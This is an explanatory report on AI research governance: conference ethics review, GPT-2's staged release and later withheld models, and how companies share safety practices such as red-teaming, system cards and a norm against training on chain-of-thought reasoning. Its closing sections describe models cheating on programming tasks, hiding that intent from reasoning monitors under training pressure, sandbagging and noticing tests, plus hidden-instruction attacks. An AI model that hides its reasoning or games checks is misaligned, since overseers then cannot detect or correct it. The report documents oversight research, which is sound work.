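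In 2020, NeurIPS sent 13 papers to its ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. Ethics review therefore made a difference to most of the papers it reached, but these were very few compared with the 1,898 papers NeurIPS published that year. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 the conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several with conditions.

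In 2020, NeurIPS sent only papers with strong technical reviews to its ethics advisers. This saved effort, since it was going to reject the weaker papers anyway. But researchers usually submit a rejected paper somewhere else, where the reviewers may not know that anyone had an ethical concern.

### What happens to flagged papers after rejection

Nishi and colleagues followed papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics review. They used ICLR because, unlike NeurIPS and ICML, it publishes all its submissions and reviews. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the 47,893 submissions they collected from 2021 to 2026. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

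The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. To find later versions, the researchers searched a large database of publications for similar titles, authors and abstracts, then compared the best matches by hand. They were confident of 446 matches. For each one, they found the reviewer's concern and checked whether the authors had changed the relevant part of the paper.

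| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in wording, such as a new paragraph on limitations | 153 | 34% |
| In both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly in procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly in methods, such as data or tests | 5 | 1% |

Seventeen percent of the papers showed a change in the research itself. For example, some authors added safety tests, and others restricted access to their data or removed information that identified people.

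The other 83% can't be read as a failure rate, because reviewers can be wrong. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. A change of wording is also sometimes the right response. ICML asks in its guidelines for "a thoughtful discussion" of the risks of certain applications, and an author who added one would count here as having made a mainly rhetorical change.

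The 17% also does not measure the effect of flags. The study made no comparison with unflagged papers, and authors who work on a project for several more months may well add tests for other reasons. On the other hand, the study could not count authors who gave up a project because of a flag. It also left out the remaining 641 flagged papers. ICLR presumably accepted most of these, and their authors had the strongest reason to do what reviewers asked.

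The review histories may explain why so little changed. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, some of which were missing from the next version. The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another had recruited 5,000 people to relabel data and accepted several concerns as fair, but thought the main criticism was about presentation. Three interviews cannot show what most authors think, but these fit the pattern in the papers.

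Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about any earlier ethics flag. This would take little effort and close the most obvious gap, although authors might not admit to a flag if nobody checked. Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before authors submit the full paper, while they can still change an experiment. That would take much more work, and demand for it may be low, judging by what happened in computer security.

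### How ethics rules developed in computer security

Security researchers have argued about ethics for longer, partly because their experiments can harm people directly. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced the ethics rules at the field's four leading conferences. They searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms related to ethics, read 99 calls for papers, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers.

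- In the 2000s, the reviewers for a conference could still meet in one room and discuss every paper. Ethical concerns came up there informally, often about research on networks of hijacked computers.
- In 2012 the Menlo Report set out ethical principles for research on information technology. None of the four conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022.
- Between 2013 and 2017, all four began to mention ethics in their calls. USENIX Security was first, with a single sentence.
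- In 2021 one of the four, IEEE S&P, accepted a paper whose authors had sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux operating system without its developers' consent. After a public controversy, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up ethics committees in 2022.
- In 2025 USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in every paper. It rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked one.

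The share of papers with ethics-related terms rose from almost none in the late 2000s to 22.3% in 2024. None of the four conferences had yet required an ethics section in every paper, so a universal rule cannot explain the rise. The rise does not prove that researchers became more reflective, because reviewers may have asked for the text, and studies of human users, where discussing ethics was already normal, may have become more numerous.

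Interviewees disagreed about the compulsory ethics section. More than half said writing about ethics helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference. An organiser said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. People who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so copying may well be more common than these interviews suggest.

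One argument for asking every author to consider harm is that the worst problems come from those who do not realise that ethics applies to them. Such authors would also be unlikely to seek voluntary advice. According to two senior interviewees, researchers could once ask for ethical advice about their papers, but the service closed because few people used it.

Security conferences have an easier task in one respect, because many of their rules concern what researchers did, such as whether they got consent or told a manufacturer about a flaw before publishing it. Reviewers can ask for evidence of those actions, but nobody can provide similar evidence about how society will use a faster training method.

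### A habit of reflection or a stock phrase?

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI* raises the hope that impact statements could eventually produce a generation of researchers who consider the effects of their work when they choose what to study. The 2020 statements offer some support for this, since most theorists wrote one even though they could have opted out. In NLP, *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) found many more ethics statements than the 90 an earlier study had collected. But the average statement was shorter in 2023 than in 2022, perhaps because the practice had spread to authors with less to say.

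Critics expect authors to learn the right phrases instead of considering harm. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that few authors in that field wrote a statement, and that many of those who did failed to engage with the ethical questions. It blames checklists like the one at NeurIPS for making ethics look like bureaucracy, and recommends a compulsory statement with good examples to follow. By contrast, several of the security researchers, who had just been required to include a statement, recommended a checklist like the one at NeurIPS.

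Some researchers copy their statements. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found an identical statement on the use of AI tools in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. That is under 1% of the 12,577 statements examined, but a search for identical text would miss lightly reworded copies. Copying does not break ICML's rules.

The evidence supports the critics when a conference asks every author a general question about harm and does little with the answers. Most authors comply, but they spend an hour or two on it and write mainly about familiar concerns. The evidence is much weaker against the idea that authors could develop a habit of considering harm, which might take years. Nobody seems to have followed the same researchers for that long, and Ashurst and colleagues caution that one year of statements is too little to judge by. When NeurIPS ended its requirement,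 researchers could have checked whether the habit outlasted the rule, but the new checklist also asked about harm, and papers no longer discussed it in a separate section that was easy to track.

Narrower questions may work better. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) looked at NeurIPS papers whose authors had hired online workers to produce data. In 2020, 12% of these papers reported what the workers earned and 18% mentioned review by an institutional review board (IRB). The 2021 NeurIPS checklist included questions about both. Many more papers then reported pay, but the share that mentioned an IRB did not increase significantly, possibly because many researchers had no such review to report.

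## What became of staged release?

Conferences can ask authors to describe possible harm, but they don't control whether a developer puts the model online. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to try to change how developers make that decision. It abandoned this method with its next model, but by late 2026 some leading companies were restricting their best models far more tightly than OpenAI had restricted GPT-2.

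### GPT-2 in four steps

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI refused to publish that version and offered one about a twelfth of the size instead. It called this an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not announce a plan to release the larger versions one at a time until May.

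| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Published samples of text from all four versions and began sharing the larger two with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report and a model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
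| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text, and a model card |

OpenAI had reasons beyond preventing misuse for withholding the model, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that the decision was also "a symbolic thing". Staff expected far more capable models within a few years and wanted the field to start changing its habits before it had to. They had also noticed that Google researchers were working on similar text generators and wanted to frame the debate before Google released one in the usual way.

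### What OpenAI found out in nine months

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as one reason to publish the full model. But a developer who reasons this way could release a dangerous model in steps that each look too small to matter.

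Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, though the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful.

OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. Its staff had monitored online forums, where a few people discussed misuse after the announcement but showed little technical skill. These discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. As with other preventive measures, the lack of visible harm does not show whether staged release worked or GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

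Solaiman and colleagues also concluded that secrecy could not stop others from replicating GPT-2 for long. OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, so motivated people could build the larger versions themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so.

### Hype or a useful precedent?

The day after the announcement, Howard observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic researchers who worked on language had reacted mostly with hostility. Many of them thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The technology news site Packt Hub reproduced some of their tweets. In one, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. In another, Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI" because OpenAI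 had done good work, made it look more important by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

People who worked on AI policy were much more positive. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that they welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur". In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), she listed factors that other developers should weigh, such as who might be harmed and whether anyone could reverse the damage.

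The critics and supporters were partly answering different questions. Most of the critics asked whether this model was dangerous enough to withhold, and most of the supporters asked whether the field needed practice for a later one. Someone could think the model was not dangerous enough to withhold and still think the field needed practice. But practising on a harmless model may lead people to take the next warning less seriously.

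Shevlane's explanation for the accusation of hype is that a new and powerful ability often makes a model both risky and impressive, so a laboratory can hardly call its model dangerous without seeming to claim a breakthrough. Progress in AI is also usually gradual. GPT-2 scored 17.5 on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower is better and the previous record was 18.3. One researcher joked that the 0.8 improvement must be what made the model dangerous.

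### Why staged release clashed with open sharing

AI researchers usually expect one another to publish their code, and often the trained model, along with a paper. This lets others check the results and build on them. It also makes a model hard to hold back, because most of the knowledge needed to rebuild it is already public.

Staged release works only if everyone who can build an equivalent model also holds it back. If ten groups can build one and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With two groups, it is 19%. The field had many groups, with ICML accepting over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations in 2020. More than half of those papers had only academic authors, and universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, whereas companies can block a paper in internal review.

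Researchers also resented losing their usual access. OpenAI named four partner groups, and nearly everyone else had to wait for the public release. Many researchers thought they were the right people to judge the risks and needed the full model to do it. A doctoral student at Berkeley made this case to Shevlane but acknowledged that if open study shows that people can misuse a model, "it's too late", because everybody already has it.

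### Who followed OpenAI and who did not

The table covers the main models of this kind that developers built or released in the year after OpenAI's announcement. Most of the information comes from Shevlane.

| Developer | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own version of GPT-2 | Withheld larger versions until OpenAI released them |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a generator of fake news | Withheld the largest version from the public until September 2019, but gave it to researchers who asked |
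| Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | An attempted copy of GPT-2 | Announced a release in June 2019, then cancelled it |
| AI21 Labs | A text generator | Released only a small version |
| NVIDIA | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | Published the code but not the trained model |
| Two graduate students at Brown University | A copy of GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Published it in August 2019 |
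| Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | Published it in September 2019 |
| Google | A chatbot, 2.6 billion parameters | Withheld it in January 2020 |
| Microsoft | Turing-NLG, 17 billion parameters | Withheld it in early 2020 |

Some developers withheld models for reasons other than agreement with OpenAI. AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues. A member of OpenAI told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

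OpenAI counted Grover as a similar staged release, although its lead author, Rowan Zellers, believed that "the biggest danger is not releasing it". Zellers argued that researchers needed such models to build defences, and the team had adapted Grover to detect fake news as well as write it. The team published the training code and sent the largest version to researchers who requested it by email, after doing little more than searching for their names online. Shevlane doubts that detectors are a sufficient defence, because websites would have to pay to run them and future models may write text that no detector can recognise.

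Leahy's change of mind is the clearest case of a norm affecting a decision about release. He had announced that he would publish his model unless somebody persuaded him not to. OpenAI staff called him and explained how propagandists might use it, which made him hesitate but did not change his plan. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 was probably not very harmful, but argued that the field needed a norm of letting developers take their time. Leahy agreed at once, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break such a norm. His model later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

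The Brown students wanted to show how easily an attacker could rebuild GPT-2. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from a Google programme, though one of them thought a patient person could rebuild the model for under $10,000. The same programme had given Leahy about $43,000 worth. One of the students said Google wanted more researchers to publish work that used its own chips, which competed with NVIDIA's.

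On 20 August, OpenAI reported that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. The Brown students published one two days later, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI still kept to its plan because it wanted to provide a complete test case of staged release. Shevlane estimates that the practice kept comparable models from malicious users for four to seven months.

### From downloads to an interface

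OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020 and did not offer the model for download. Users instead sent text to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and got the model's reply. This let OpenAI see how people used the model, forbid some uses and cut off anyone who broke the rules. It can do none of this once people have a copy of the model on their own computers.

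GPT-3's size made this control last longer. The model cost millions of dollars to train and was too large to run on one ordinary machine, so outsiders could not easily rebuild it or run it without the interface. Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat". EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped to lead, tried to build an open equivalent, but a shortage of chips delayed the work. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the group's largest model was still a ninth of GPT-3's size. Leahy now favoured open release, so that researchers without much money could study how such models work.

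The interface began as an internal research tool at OpenAI, but staff soon saw that it could also be a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. Shevlane sees the interface as both a business strategy and a way to limit misuse, and does not claim to know which mattered more to OpenAI's leaders. Cohere and AI21 copied the arrangement. AI21 seems to have borrowed closely, since the links on its own name in its terms of use often led to OpenAI's charter.

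GPT-3's abilities became widely known even though OpenAI restricted access to the model. OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it dull, partly because some staff worried about speeding up the race towards more powerful AI. In July 2020, early users of the interface posted examples of GPT-3 writing code, and the model became one of the most talked-about in AI up to that time.

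### A wider choice of release methods

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, tried to turn the GPT-2 debate into shared rules. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI for researchers and managers from several organisations, who could not agree on whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. The Partnership later published six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals, but it had no power to enforce them.

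It also described several ways to time a release. A developer can release in stages, wait until protections are ready, set a date in advance, or wait for an event, such as a rival being about to publish similar work. The Partnership compared this with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker before telling the public. AI researchers often have nobody to warn, because no company can fix some of the weaknesses involved, such as the human eye's inability to detect convincing fake video.

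Both the Partnership and Crootof worried that companies would use safety as a pretext for protecting their intellectual property. Crootof proposed that developers explain what a model can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This helps only if outsiders can check the explanation, which is difficult without access to the model.

Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and then moved to Hugging Face, set out six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*:

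| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though they may read about the model | Gopher, by DeepMind |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests on a website or in an app | Midjourney |
| API | Connect their own programs, under the company's rules | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | OPT-175B, by Meta |
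| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and other components | BLOOM, by the BigScience research community |

Openness makes it easier for outsiders to study a model and harder for its developer to prevent misuse. After GPT-2, developers of large language models mostly moved towards more closed releases, while models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open. This shift does not prove that GPT-2 set a precedent, because large models were also becoming more expensive and more profitable.

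A gradual release can also fail because of a leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the model later, but somebody leaked it after 12 days.

### Restricted and withheld models in 2026

By late 2026 some companies were limiting who could use a model even through an interface. In October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among the models it compared, only selected users had access to it.

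OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. In November OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

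Researchers reacted very differently than in 2019. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release after poor safety tests, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield also welcomed the news, but argued that clear regulation mattered more than slowing down.

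A few comments gathered for journalists cannot show what the whole field thinks. The researchers also had less to lose this time, because OpenAI had long kept its leading models on its own servers, whereas in 2019 they had expected to download GPT-2 and study it. They may therefore have approved because they were used to closed models, rather than because they had come to accept OpenAI's earlier argument.

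Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until its filters against misuse improved. He also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The pause on releases resembles the Partnership's option of waiting until protections are ready. Anthropic did not commit to a date, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has kept its word or lowered its standard.

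### Changed norms or convenient interests?

One explanation for the return of restricted release is that developers now believe they should not release a model until it is safe enough. Another is that restriction now benefits them, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can charge for it, make it harder to copy and avoid some of the blame for misuse.

The events of 2019 partly support both explanations. Leahy had no product to protect and gave up a chance of fame, so his decision is hard to explain without a norm. But Google withheld its own chatbot while its cloud-computing programme paid for other people's copies of GPT-2. If the company as a whole had accepted a norm of caution, it would probably not have done both.

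Commercial interests explain the lasting move to interfaces better than norms do, because companies kept using interfaces long after OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full without apparent harm. But the wish to sell access explains only why a company does not let people download its model. A company that refuses to sell access earns nothing from the model, so the decisions of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are better evidence that norms inside these companies had changed. Fear of a costly accident could also explain those decisions.

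Anthropic's pause may have hurt it less than one would expect. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose on the news. Investors may have seen caution as good for business, or the price may have risen for some other reason. Nolan also notes that Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, which gave it another reason to pause. None of this shows that Amodei was insincere. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had warned that commercial incentives could drive companies into "a race to the bottom", so he evidently did not expect the market always to reward caution. Holding back will be harder if a rival releases a better model and Anthropic starts to lose customers.

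Norms may have changed at some companies, but not across the field. Developers continue to release open-weight models, and they can defend the practice because it lets outsiders examine a model and keeps a few rich companies from controlling the technology. Many people on both sides, whether they withhold models or publish them, believe they are acting responsibly.

### What a few months can buy

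Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

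A company that holds back a model keeps it from malicious users only until someone else publishes an equivalent. If the company waits nine months and an open equivalent appears after six, the last three months achieve little, which is roughly what happened with GPT-2. Given the gaps between closed and open-weight models measured in 2026, a long delay by one company would prevent misuse of a given ability for perhaps three to seven months. The protection could last longer if open-weight developers learn partly from using the closed models, since they would then have to wait too. A delay will also make open-weight models appear to catch up in Raschka's comparison, which leaves out closed models that the public cannot use.

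The value of a few months' delay depends on how people use the time. Software companies could fix flaws that a new model has found, and each fix would still protect users after an equivalent open model appeared. With GPT-2, the danger was mostly that readers would believe false text, and nine months of research produced a detector that OpenAI considered inadequate on its own.

Delaying training can postpone an ability itself, rather than just keep it from the public, but it may not postpone it by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks and found that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over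 China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants governments to require testing and to block models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

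## How do safety practices pass from one AI company to another?

The leading AI companies now publish long reports on their models' faults and copy rivals' safety rules. Their reasons for doing so are less obvious than their reasons for restricting access to a model, which can be profitable. Practices could pass between companies when staff change employers, when researchers at rival companies write papers together, or when the same outside testers examine several companies' models. Companies may also compete to look responsible, or imitate one another when they are unsure what to do.

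Job changes, joint papers and shared testers leave records, such as lists of authors, but copying driven by rivalry or uncertainty mostly doesn't, because companies rarely say publicly whom they were trying to match. The available evidence will therefore tend to favour personal contacts as the explanation for how practices spread, even if rivalry matters just as much.

### Red-teaming since 2022

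A small group of researchers first applied red-teaming to language models on a large scale. In early 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which one model wrote test questions for another. Later that year Perez also co-wrote Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*.

The Anthropic study covered models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained on people's ratings of their answers became harder to red-team as they grew. Size made no clear difference to how hard the other kinds were to red-team, including a plain model and one with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks, its instructions to testers and its statistical methods, which let other companies copy the method without hiring anyone from Anthropic. It hoped the field would develop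 "shared norms, practices, and technical standards".

There is good evidence that people carried red-teaming between companies, at least early on. Perez worked on both 2022 studies. Amanda Askell co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, which included outside tests for misuse, and later co-wrote the Anthropic study. A company that already wants red-teaming may hire people who have done it, so this does not prove that either researcher persuaded a new employer to adopt it.

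An exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 extended red-teaming to a wider group. Visitors tried to make models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others misbehave. Concern for reputation may have helped bring the companies together, since a leading company's absence would have been conspicuous, but this is only a plausible explanation.

Outside testers now provide a clearer link between companies. The security company Gray Swan ran the same red-teaming benchmark on 25 model variants from different developers, and Anthropic published the results in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. The testing group METR has evaluated OpenAI's models and reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section on independent outside testing. Shared testers can spread a method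 quickly, because a company that hires them gets tests they have already used on its rivals.

### One word for several activities

Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors complained in 2024 that "red-teaming" had no settled meaning. Anthropic's documents support this. In *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), a "Frontier Red Team" measures whether the model has dangerous abilities, outside experts test its abilities in biology, and Gray Swan tests whether hidden instructions can divert it from its task. Anthropic ran the Gray Swan benchmark on the smaller Haiku 4.5, released a month earlier, but held no sessions with experts on dangerous abilities.

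A company could accurately quote very different figures from even a single benchmark. Gray Swan reports how often an attack works on the first attempt and how often it works at least once in up to ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the first figure would be 5% and the second would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

One response to this criticism is to agree on a definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief called *What is red teaming?* in 2023. But a shared definition does not settle how to score the results, and researchers were still working on that in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

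Another reply is that different models should get different tests. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a lighter assessment on the grounds that it was built for speed and low cost and did not advance what AI can do. This is a sensible way to use experts' time, provided the company describes what it skipped, as Anthropic did. The criticism still applies to a company that announces "extensive red-teaming" without giving details.

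### How the system card changed hands

Meta's Instagram pilot supplied the name "system card". In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) also credit Meta with formalising the idea that risk depends on the whole product and not just on the model inside it. OpenAI used the name in April 2022, two months after the pilot, for a report on its image generator DALL·E 2, and again in 2023 for GPT-4. OpenAI later acknowledged system cards as an inspiration, and such direct evidence of borrowing is rare in this history.

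OpenAI borrowed the name of Meta's system cards more than their content. Meta later published 22 cards for ordinary users of Facebook and Instagram, while OpenAI used the name for safety reports on new models. Anthropic followed OpenAI's version, and by 2025 it was calling its reports system cards too, although it keeps related material in an online folder called "model-cards" and sometimes uses the older name, "model card", in the text. The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021 cannot have brought the system card with them, because OpenAI had not yet published one.

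Other companies publish similar information under other names. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" and Google's model cards, and complain that these formats have no common structure. Elon Musk's xAI also used the older name for its *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated August 2025, when customers were already using the model.

The contents pages of two long reports show how far these documents have converged. The page counts are approximate.

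| Topic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 150 pages | More than 90 pages |
| Ordinary abilities, such as coding and mathematics | 22 pages | No chapter in the first 90 pages |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 14 pages | 12 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 8 pages | 7 pages |
| Manipulation of people | No section | 15 pages |
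| Welfare of the model itself | 4 pages | No section in the first 90 pages |

The chapters on weapons and cyberattacks are very similar in length. Both reports also discuss whether the model notices that it is being tested and whether it deliberately does badly. Anthropic covered these topics a year earlier, so Google may have followed its example. But researchers at both companies could also have run into the same problem in their own models, and a list of contents isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

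The length of a system card is a poor guide to how much testing a company did. Anthropic left ordinary abilities out of the five system cards before Opus 4.5's and put those results in its launch announcements, so part of the Opus 4.5 card's length comes from moving them back. Length also varies within a company, as Anthropic's card for Haiku 4.5 has about 40 pages, while its 2026 card for Opus 4.8 has at least 143, judging by the page references in a discussion of Anthropic's training errors.

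Companies may cover the same topics because they copy each other when they are unsure what to include, since leaving out a topic that a rival has covered invites obvious criticism. Competition for reputation would produce much the same overlap. It might also lead companies to add topics that rivals have not covered, such as Anthropic's section on model welfare, but concern for the models could also explain that addition.

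### The norm on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. The norm is for developers not to reward or penalise the model for what it writes there, because a model penalised for mentioning a shortcut may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

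*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that one model could catch another cheating at programming tasks far more reliably by reading its reasoning than by watching only its actions. When the researchers made this check part of training, light pressure produced more capable and better-behaved models, but with enough pressure the models learned to hide their intent. Companies that follow the norm against such training therefore give up something that works in the short run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the finding into an easily remembered rule, never to train on the signal used to detect misbehavior.

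In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), 41 researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, report the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Eleven of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, with others from Meta, Amazon, METR and the British government's AI Security Institute. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers.

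The appeal is more cautious than Mowshowitz's rule. Korbak and colleagues allow that directly shaping a model's reasoning might sometimes improve safety more than it harms monitoring. They also warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety, since a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down.

The joint paper is the best-documented channel in this whole history, because its effects appear in later documents:

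- In October 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offered other developers a ready-made test of whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. They work at Google DeepMind, and two of the four had signed the appeal.
- The same month, Anthropic cited the appeal in its card for Haiku 4.5 and disclosed how it had treated the model's reasoning in training.
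- In 2026, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 included results from a monitoring test that OpenAI researchers had developed.
- Anca Dragan, who had signed the appeal at Google DeepMind, co-wrote Google's October 2026 post on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon.

Public criticism probably also played a part. In autumn 2025, outside researchers complained that Anthropic had included a section on reasoning in its Sonnet 4.5 card without disclosing whether it trained against the model's reasoning. Anthropic then disclosed this for both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It left the information out of the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, then added a paragraph on 5 December after critics noticed. The timing suggests that the company was responding to its critics, though the omission may have been an oversight it would have corrected anyway.

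The added paragraph describes a narrower practice than Anthropic's list of changes does. The list refers to "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". According to the paragraph, Anthropic did not reward or penalise the reasoning during reinforcement learning, but earlier in training it did teach the model to imitate some reasoning by previous models. If those models had learned to leave things out of their reasoning, the new one could learn to do the same.

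### Three companies that broke it by accident

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported breaking the norm, or coming close to it, by mistake.

| Company | Stated practice | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Told METR in 2025 that it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 to hide bad intentions | Automated graders could see the reasoning in part of the training of several models, including up to 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
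| Anthropic | Stated in late 2025 that reasoning earned no rewards or penalties in reinforcement learning | An error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of attempts for Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Google | Stated in October 2026 that it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning | A penalty for shortcuts reached the reasoning in a small training run |

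Google's accident shows most clearly why the norm exists. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain the company's policy, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the full report. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

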